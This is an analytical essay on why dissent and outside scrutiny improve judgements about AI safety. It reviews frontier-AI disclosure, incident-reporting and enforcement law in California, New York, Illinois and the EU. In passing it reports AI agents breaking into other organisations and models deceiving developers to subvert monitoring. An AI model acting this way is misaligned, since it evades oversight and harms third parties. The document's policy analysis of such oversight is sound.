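In a group of eleven that decides by majority vote, six members who follow the same source are enough to remove the whole benefit of voting, because they always vote together and outnumber the rest. Similarly, if a developer's statement is the only source on whether its monitoring works, any number of readers will be exactly as reliable as that statement, because their agreement adds no evidence.

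The problem may be worse than this, because a developer's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If 60 per cent of models were safe, a company that called every model safe would be right 60 per cent of the time and wrong about every dangerous one. Average accuracy is therefore not enough, and how often the source is right about dangerous models matters most.

One critic with access can make collective judgement much more reliable. Suppose 60% of a developer's statements are true, and an external evaluator exposes half of the false ones but wrongly disputes a tenth of the true ones. If people believe the evaluator whenever the two disagree, and the developer otherwise, they will be right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. That is almost as good as a majority vote among eleven independent people who are each right 60% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show why giving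 one competent outsider access may help more than finding a larger audience for the developer's own documents.

Complete independence is probably impossible. In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the premises of independence and competence are in tension. People who share evidence tend to make the same mistakes. If we look only at how each person interprets the shared evidence, their errors might be independent. But sometimes that evidence is misleading, and then each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

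For example, suppose the public record on AI safety points the right way on 70 per cent of questions and the wrong way on the rest. Each reader has a 60 per cent chance of being right where the record is good and a 40 per cent chance where it is misleading. One reader is then right 54 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven readers is right about 60 per cent of the time. A huge crowd approaches 70 per cent but never exceeds it. Dietrich and Spiekermann likewise conclude that larger groups are more reliable but huge groups are not infallible. To get past 70 per cent in this example, somebody has to improve the record.

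Anderson finds the jury theorem a poor model of democracy for other reasons. Diversity plays no role in it, since a group of similar people would do as well as a varied one if both groups were equally competent and independent. Discussion before the vote seems to threaten independence, and the model leaves out everything that happens after the vote.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Diversity is central to the second model, which the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their computer simulation, problem solvers search a ring of numbered positions for the one with the highest value. Each solver has a few step sizes, tries them in order, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one stopped. Hong and Page found that a team of solvers picked at random often beat a team of those who did best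 alone. The best performers tended to use similar steps and so stopped in the same places, while a random team was more likely to include someone who could find a higher value from there.

They also proved a theorem to this effect. It assumes that the pool of solvers is large, that every solver sometimes gets stuck, and that somebody in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used the result to argue that democracies can reason better than small groups of experts.

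In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial. If somebody can always improve on any position short of the best, a large enough random group will include the people needed to reach the best one, whereas the "best" group in the proof amounts to many copies of one person. She also argued that randomness produces the simulation result that Hong and Page attribute to diversity. The philosopher Patrick Grim and his colleagues reported in 2019 that the result depends on the kind of problem. Hong and Page had given neighbouring positions unrelated values, so skill at one problem was little use on the next. On smoother problems, where skill carries over, groups of the best performers could do better.

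Everyone in the model also agrees on which positions are better and recognises an improvement on sight. But people deciding whether a company should release an AI model may want different things from it, and many could not tell a better safeguard from a worse one. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for letting randomly chosen citizens overrule security specialists. It does suggest that a second team with the same training as the first will probably miss the same flaws. An external evaluator with different methods may find more, even if its staff are less accomplished.

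### Dissent after the decision

Anderson prefers Dewey's experimental model, in which a policy is a hypothesis that citizens help to test. In one of her examples, village forestry groups in India and Nepal largely excluded women. The women gathered much of the firewood and fodder and knew things about the forest that the men on the committees did not, so the men's rules worked badly. More voting among the same men would not have supplied the missing knowledge, which the women could have offered before the committees made the rules and again after the rules began to fail.

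Dissent is useful before, during and after a decision. Beforehand, objectors point out problems that the majority has overlooked. At the vote, a visible minority shows that the matter is unsettled. Afterwards, the people who expected the policy to fail have the strongest motive to notice if it does, so a group that presses them to agree loses some of its best observers.

Condorcet's model has no role for criticism and dissent. If the majority is probably right, the minority is probably wrong, and its continued objections look like stubbornness. On the standard view, democracy is valuable because it tends to find the correct answer. Fabienne Peter objects in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* that this view tends to treat lasting dissent as a sign of error. She thinks sustained argument may instead bring out aspects of a question that nobody yet understands well, and she accepts that a pragmatist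 approach like Anderson's may help to explain this.

An AI developer has reason to keep a record of internal disagreement. Suppose a company releases a model over the objections of two safety staff who think its risk assessment is too optimistic. Their objection includes a prediction about which flaws its monitoring will miss. If the company writes that prediction down and somebody checks six months later which flaws were missed, the company and its regulator can learn from the disagreement, whoever was right.

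The check would not always settle the dispute. If the dissenters put the chance of a serious accident at one in twenty, six months without one is only weak evidence against them. A newer model may also have replaced the one they were worried about. It is therefore better to record predictions about frequent, observable events, such as how many planted flaws get past review, as well as catastrophes. Dissent can also delay a useful product, and critics may be uninformed or act in bad faith, so a company needs some way of deciding which objections deserve an answer.

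### Longino and Kitcher on criticism that works

The philosopher of science Helen Longino gave an account of this in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She argued that a scientific community is objective to the extent that criticism can change what it believes, because individual scientists bring assumptions that they may not notice themselves. She set out four conditions for effective criticism:

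- **Venues.** There must be recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and the community should value it as it values original research.
- **Uptake.** People must respond to criticism, and their beliefs must change over time because of it. They do not have to accept every objection.
- **Public standards.** Critics and those they criticise must share some standards that both can appeal to. The standards are themselves open to criticism.
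- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** The community must take everyone qualified to contribute seriously, whatever their power or status. "Tempered" means that people can still differ in how much they know.

These conditions demand more than freedom of speech. A researcher who posts a careful criticism of a developer's safety test has a venue of sorts, but there may be no uptake if nobody at the company has to reply. If the company never stated what result would have counted as a failure, it can answer any criticism by saying that the result was acceptable. If it has shown the logs only to its own staff, it can dismiss the critic as ill-informed, which may be true because the company withheld the logs.

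Longino's conditions also provide some protection against bad-faith critics. Uptake applies to both sides, so a critic who ignores good answers and repeats the same objection is no longer owed a reply. It is difficult, however, to decide who counts as a qualified critic. A developer that makes this decision itself can exclude critics it finds inconvenient, but without any screening its engineers may spend much of their time answering baseless objections. A regulator or an independent scientific body could decide instead, although it would sometimes misjudge people too.

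Criticism of a test, however good, cannot make up for tests that nobody ran, so it also matters how researchers choose their questions. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when its research priorities match those that an ideal group of citizens would choose. These imagined citizens first say what they want from research. They then revise their preferences after learning from experts what each line of research might achieve and from one another what other people need. Experts estimate how likely each project is to succeed, and the group settles on an agenda within moral limits on how researchers may do the work.

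Kitcher's ideal discussion among informed citizens is a standard for judging real agendas, and he did not expect anyone to hold it. A developer might test thoroughly for misuse that would embarrass it but hardly at all for gradual harms to people who are not its customers, and each published result could still be accurate. By Kitcher's standard, the fault is that informed citizens would probably have asked other questions as well. But it is often unclear what an ideal group would choose, and a company can always claim that the group would have agreed with it. A hypothetical agreement also gives no actual person a right. In practice, the standard can support a duty for developers to state what they left untested and a power for public bodies to commission the missing work.

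### Publics that have interests

Some political theorists doubt that democracy should be defended by its ability to find correct answers. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, notes that the doubters include followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls, who separate politics from the pursuit of truth for different reasons. They also include theorists who see politics as a permanent contest, and others who value democratic procedures because they treat people as equals. The objection applies especially to the jury theorem, which assumes, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, that one alternative is objectively correct. That is a fair assumption for many questions about AI, such as whether monitoring caught planted flaws, but not for the question of how much danger to accept.

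The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han also criticise research on AI and democracy for relying too much on having randomly chosen citizens deliberate, or on using AI to combine people's opinions. Both approaches treat people as disinterested individuals and ignore power. Farrell and Han argue that people form political views as members of groups, bargain over their interests, and accept defeats because they expect to meet the same opponents again. A panel that meets for a few weekends and then disbands cannot do this, and it has no lasting organisation with which to insist on a response.

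One example, from a book by David Robinson, is an algorithm for allocating kidneys to transplant patients in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families, who had different ideas of fairness. Reaching a compromise took ten years. Not everyone was happy with it, but most of those involved could accept it. They had an obvious interest in the outcome and had learned over the years to deal with one another.

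Another example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota whose members include churches, Islamic centres and child-care providers. In 2022 the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion, which angered some members and pleased others. The group stayed together, and in 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. Farrell and Han attribute its survival to years of regular meetings in which leaders practised negotiating their differences.

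Farrell and Han's argument about how citizens gain influence is persuasive, but their examples do not transfer easily to frontier AI. Unlike kidney patients, the victims of a possible future accident do not know who they are. Ten years of negotiation would also span many generations of models. Farrell and Han concede that they have exaggerated the contrast with their opponents, that citizens' juries have a supporting role, and that organised publics can be destructive, as some civic associations were in Weimar Germany.

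Their argument also seems to conflict with Condorcet's, which requires independent voters, because members of a loyal organisation constantly influence one another. The conflict is smaller than it first appears, since people need independence to find out whether a safeguard works and organisation to make a developer respond. An association of patients, workers or consumers could hire an evaluator without telling her what to find.

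None of these writers drew up legal duties for AI developers. The entries in the right-hand column of the following table are derived from their arguments, and each is only a candidate until there is evidence that it works.

| What reliable judgement requires | Whose argument supports it | Candidate right or duty |
|---|---|---|
| People can contradict a claim on which others act | Peirce, Mill | A privilege for staff and outsiders to criticise safety claims, which no contract can remove |
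| There are several sources, with different methods and faults | Condorcet; Hong and Page, more weakly | Access for external evaluators whom the developer does not choose |
| Dissent continues after a decision | Anderson | A duty to record internal disagreement, report it to a public body and review the decision on a fixed date |
| Criticism receives an answer | Longino | A right to complain, and a duty to reply with reasons by a deadline |
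| Both sides can appeal to known standards | Longino | A duty to publish, before testing, which results would count as failure |
| Outsiders can influence which questions researchers study | Kitcher | A duty to state what the developer left untested, and a public power to commission tests |
| Affected people can organise and persist | Farrell and Han | A right for associations, as well as individuals, to complain and seek review |

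## What the law requires developers to publish or report

A few of these candidate duties are already law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed an act on frontier AI, and the European Union regulates the same companies under its AI Act of 2024. All four laws require developers to publish some documents and send others to a public body in confidence.

### The four regimes

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois copied most of the bill in their own laws, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three acts as a single regulatory template with local additions.

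The state acts cover anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The New York act excludes firms that only host such a model or build products on it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is an odd proxy for danger, because a start-up with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model without California requiring it to produce a safety framework or any account of the risks from using the model internally.

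Large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the capabilities at which the company would consider a model dangerous, its response when a model reaches them, its use of outside testers, and its protection of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model). The company sets these thresholds itself. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. California's law requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The difference may matter if a company publishes generalities.

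Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model by the day they release it. A smaller developer's report only has to give basic product information: the release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

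Developers have to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model. The acts define deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when it is shared mainly for development or evaluation. A company that keeps a model for its own engineers therefore never has to publish a transparency report on it, even if the model writes most of its successor's code. The public can read what the company's framework says about internal use in general, but assessments of a particular internal model go to a state office in summary.

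The EU sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Its duties on such models have applied since August 2025. A Code of Practice explains these duties, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model's risks. They publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

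| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | As California | As California | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) |
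| What everyone can read | Safety framework; transparency report on each released model | As California, plus a list of registered large developers | As New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; in some cases, summaries of the framework and model report |
| What only a public body receives | Incident reports; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | As California | As California | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
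| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

Europe's regulator learns more than California's about released models. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish and does not require them to send the state the unredacted version, so for released models the state routinely receives only what the public can read. However, Californians, unlike Europeans, can count on a published summary for every new model from a large developer.

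### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state acts define a critical safety incident in the same way for reporting purposes. Any one of the following qualifies:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
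- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

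This definition excludes many events that most people would call serious. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft. California's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition, which covers theft of weights that causes property damage, but that definition does not govern what companies must report. If a chatbot helped a poisoner kill ten people, the incident would also be excluded, because ten deaths is well short of fifty. A near miss counts only if the model deceived its developer and the episode showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. The developer itself makes the first judgement about whether the episode showed this.

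The break-in at Hugging Face showed how narrow the definition is. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover it, and that the law's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake. Under the law's text, a break-in at another company is not theft of the developer's weights, and it does not meet the clauses on harm unless it causes injuries or enormous losses. The clause on deception comes closest, but it applies only if the model deceived its own developer, so tricking the victim's security systems would not be enough.

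In August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the right kind of event, but in the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks only for monitoring, and a company can monitor an incident without telling anyone. The amendment would also need to require developers to report what they find.

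The European definition is broader. It can include a single death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights. Signatories have two days to make an initial report on an infrastructure disruption, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

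How long a developer has to report an incident in the United States depends partly on when the reporting period begins. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, which a company might date from the end of its own investigation. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer has less room to delay. The 24-hour warning about an imminent danger to life goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

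### What citizens can report and what the state tells them

Members of the public may report incidents in California. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services links to a portal where they and developers can report confidentially on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The act requires the reporting mechanism to cover the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model, though an outsider will often not know the last two.

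The office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so a citizen can send a report but has no right to have it read. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

From January 2027, California's office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not expressly require the office to publish the report, but it does not exempt the report from public-records law either, so a citizen could presumably obtain a copy. The report may not be very informative, because the law covers only a few companies and defines incidents narrowly. There could be one incident in a year or none, and the office could hardly describe a single incident in detail without revealing which company was involved.

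California's report does not have to cover the summaries of internal-use risk. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Those two states also ask for any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which would allow officials to describe internal use in general terms.

### A citizen's request for a quarterly risk assessment

California's act does not require the company to release the internal risk assessment described earlier, which two members of the safety team thought too optimistic. The company only has to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. In New York and Illinois, a different schedule requires the state's agreement. None of the acts specifies what the summary must contain, so the company can leave out the two members' disagreement.

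Inside the office, only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the summary. California's act allows officials to pass incident reports and reports from employees to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government. That permission does not cover the internal-use summaries, so legislators may never see them. New York's act lets its office share them with other government bodies.

The citizen could file a request under the California Public Records Act. Normally an agency must remove the exempt parts of a record and release the rest. But SB 53 exempts the internal-use reports entirely, so the office can refuse without considering whether some paragraphs are harmless or whether the public has a strong reason to read them. The same exemption covers incident reports, and CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news organisation, noted that even the copies sent to legislators may be redacted.

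She would be better placed asking about a document the developer had to publish than about the quarterly summary, which has no public version. The developer may remove from a published document only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A reader of a redacted framework therefore usually knows that something is missing and roughly what it is.

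In New York, the request might get a little further because of an apparent drafting mistake. The amending bill exempts reports on internal-use risk "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them to the state is in section 1422. Section 1421, as codified in New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), contains no such duty. A citizen could argue that the exemption therefore does not apply to the quarterly summaries. The state would answer that the legislature's intention is obvious. New York's records law also separately protects trade secrets whose release would cause a company substantial competitive injury. The Illinois act's exemption cites the correct section.

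In Europe, the nearest equivalent is part of the model report. Charnock and colleagues quote the Code's requirement that the report describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office must treat the report as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act, but EU citizens and residents can still ask the Commission for it under a 2001 regulation on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

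Under that exception, the European requester, unlike the Californian, can accept that the file contains trade secrets and still argue that the danger to the public matters more. She may well lose, because the EU courts have let institutions presume that whole classes of files are confidential, and the exception does not apply where disclosure would undermine public security.

### Reasons for secrecy and replies to them

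California's constitution requires the Legislature to give a reason when it restricts access to public records. For SB 53, it found that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This reason is convincing for a report on an ongoing break-in, because attackers would benefit from learning which of their methods the company has noticed. It is much less convincing for a two-year-old assessment of a model the company no longer uses, but the exemption has no time limit.

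The act also relies on redaction for released models, whose transparency reports must summarise assessments of the same catastrophic risks. One argument for secrecy is that internal models may work closer to the company's weights and training systems, so details of their safeguards are more useful to a thief. Another is that companies would write blander summaries for the state if they expected everyone to read them. Both arguments justify withholding technical details and perhaps delaying publication, but they are weaker reasons for withholding the overall conclusion.

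Charnock and colleagues accept that publishing figures on computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors long before the model's release. If the figures showed a large shift towards internal research, competitors might also speed up their own. They propose telling regulators or auditors first, publishing some of the information after a short delay, and giving proportions or broad summaries instead of exact amounts.

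American developers could also take this objection to court, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property and the courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no such claim over data it had submitted knowing that the government might disclose them, but could have one over data submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients. Legislators who want the public to see internal-use reports therefore have a reason to say so before companies submit them. Because California has promised secrecy, it might find it difficult to publish the reports it already holds.

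Developers can also object that the state is forcing them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. But courts give the state more latitude when it requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California sided with companies against parts of two state laws. One required social media companies to report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessments to the state on request.

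Those two laws made companies take positions on lawful speech, often by other people. SB 53 concerns dangers from the company's own product and lets the company choose its thresholds and wording, so an AI developer would have a weaker case for arguing that a catastrophic-risk assessment is also a compelled opinion on a controversial subject. The case would be weaker still against a duty to publish test results, which are facts rather than predictions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised both the trade-secret and free-speech objections when it sued California in December 2025 over a separate law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

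### A proposal on internal use

The April 2026 proposal by Charnock and colleagues would specify some of the content of the quarterly summaries. It applies to any model that does privileged work inside the company, even if outsiders can also use it. Other writers count only unreleased models, which would leave out a released model that also helps train its successor.

Under the proposal, a developer would provide four kinds of information. On capabilities, it would state how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few tests of research and programming ability, and what share of its internal computing they use. On usage, it would describe the models' tasks and how closely people supervise them. On safety measures, it would say whether it had deliberately tried to make a model fool its monitors. On governance, it would list forbidden uses, such as letting a model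 modify its own weights, and give the approximate number and seniority of staff with access.

Most of this seems practical. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores every 90 days or after a major update to a model, whichever comes sooner, and developers already publish many such scores for released models. But they warn that the best models may soon reach the top of these tests, after which the scores would reveal little. They also concede that a company may face public or regulatory criticism for disclosing that its models work with little human oversight, and that no redaction can fully remove this risk. However, disclosure is partly meant to allow such criticism, so the risk to the company does not justify withholding the information from the public.

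The list does not cover whether any staff disagreed with the safety assessment. A regulator could add this with almost no effort, for example by asking how many of the people who worked on an assessment declined to endorse its conclusion.

New York could most easily adopt such a list. Its act lets the state office make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so the office could require more detailed summaries and perhaps publish part of them. SB 53 gives California's office no comparable power. That office can set up the reporting channels and recognise equivalent federal rules, but the Legislature would probably have to amend the act to make a list of contents binding.

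### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all three state acts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, originally set at ten years. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a December 2025 executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of lawsuits or lost funding may discourage states from passing new ones.

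New York enacted its law anyway, and Illinois followed in July 2026. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with the questions SB 53 addresses, and they hoped California's experience would inform federal policy.

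A federal law modelled on SB 53 might reduce scrutiny if it barred states from going further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If Congress made SB 53 the national maximum, Illinois would lose its annual audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two states have no equivalent.

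Federal rules could reduce what California learns about incidents, even without pre-empting state law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, even if that rule does not require reports to the state. Incidents that companies reported only to the federal government might then be missing from California's annual report. New York guarded against this by requiring companies that comply through a federal rule to send its office a copy of each report at the same time.

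## Who may inspect, audit, complain and sue

An official who sees only a developer's quarterly summary will not know if it leaves out engineers who dissented. Someone therefore needs the power to demand more information and to penalise a company that refuses. In the European Union, this is the job of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. American states leave it mostly to their attorneys general, and Britain has no law that gives a public body this power over frontier models in particular.

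### The AI Office's powers, in the order it would use them

The EU's duties on model providers (the AI Act's term for companies that put models on the European market) began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission still prefers to start informally, describing "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the AI Office's first choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

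The European Commission's first formal step is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it may demand the documents that the Act already requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. This is the closest the Act comes to an inspection of a frontier model, but Articles 91 to 93 do not mention entering a provider's offices or questioning its staff. Mondaq's *The European Commission's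 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can do both when it investigates AI *systems* under its exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The office could therefore interview engineers about the chatbot, but would apparently have to rely on written requests to investigate how the company uses the underlying model internally.

The third step is for the Commission to order correction under Article 93. It can require a provider to comply with its documentation duties, and to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers during discussions to fix the problem, the Commission may make the provider's promises binding and close the case.

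The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld information, refused access or ignored an order. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

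### The first requests and the people who read the answers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and he presumably saw some of the requests. Mondaq dates them to 29 August. In one set, the office asked about safety and security, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor models already on the market. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. It asked them for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with copyright law.

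The documents' title, "Simple request for information", could wrongly suggest that a reply is optional. A company need not answer a simple request under the rules for AI systems, but Article 91 requires a model provider to reply.

A harder dispute is whether the office has authority over models that are still in testing. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations, both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the office has no authority here, because Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may stem from their *development*. Bloomberg's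 *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the case, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, while the Commission said it had so far only sent requests.

The Commission's reading makes better sense of Article 55, which would otherwise barely cover development. But if the lawyers' reading prevails, European inspectors will have the same blind spot as readers of American transparency reports, and a company will be able to avoid inspection of its most capable model by not selling it.

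The office's capacity is another constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official gave slightly different figures: 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The copyright requests alone created about one file for each member of the compliance team.

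AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding another 38 people, but Soares found that these posts were only proposed and depended on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right for evaluations, which need scarce experts, but a standard letter about a missing document takes little effort to send. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on what the companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

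### Complaints that the public cannot make

Article 85 of the EU AI Act appears to give the public a broad right to complain. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170*, part of the Act's official explanation, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, adds that a complainant needs no special interest in the matter.

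The European Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers, but its *AI Act complaints tool* covers only AI systems and expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Those articles contain nearly all the duties that matter for scrutinising frontier developers: technical documentation, training data summaries, model evaluations, assessing and reducing systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity.

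The form is probably no narrower than the Act, which would mean the gap is in the law as well as on the website. A citizen could argue otherwise, because Article 85 refers to any infringement. But the Commission would reply that Article 85 sends complaints to market surveillance authorities, which do not supervise models, and that Article 89 deals separately with complaints about models.

Article 89 gives "downstream providers", companies that build their own products on someone else's model, the right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them complain about breaches of any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. A firm that sells a booking assistant could complain that the developer of the underlying model had not properly assessed whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a biosecurity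 professor who had found the flaw could not, unless she also built a product on the model.

The rule makes some sense, because downstream firms depend on the developer's documents and may notice when they are wrong. But these firms also depend on the developer for their product and may not want to annoy it. They have little commercial reason to worry about dangers to people who are not their customers. An association of citizens might get round the rule by putting on the market a simple service built on the model it wanted to complain about. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept this.

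Citizens can still write to the office. An official told Soares that it would monitor concerns raised by the public, and insiders have a separate whistleblower tool. EU law entitles anyone who writes to the Commission in an official EU language to a reply. In Hohfeld's terms, the writer has a claim to an answer but not to an investigation, because the Commission has no duty to act on the letter. The Commission promises people who can use the public complaints tool a reference number and a notice if the complaint falls outside its remit, but it does not promise them a decision with reasons.

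EU law gives individuals stronger rights elsewhere. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who complains about misuse of her data can take the authority to court if it does not deal with the complaint or tell her about its progress within three months. She can also sue the company. The AI Act itself gives stronger rights under its ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. When the ban began in December 2026, the Commission said that individuals could complain to the authorities or enforce the rules directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

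The difference may reflect how the harms arise. Someone whose image an app has misused can show an injury and identify the company responsible, whereas a poor risk assessment puts everyone at slightly greater risk and may injure nobody. That is a reason not to award damages for a poor assessment, but a weak reason to refuse complaints about one, because assessments are meant to find problems before anyone is hurt.

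### Attorneys general, audits and an accord

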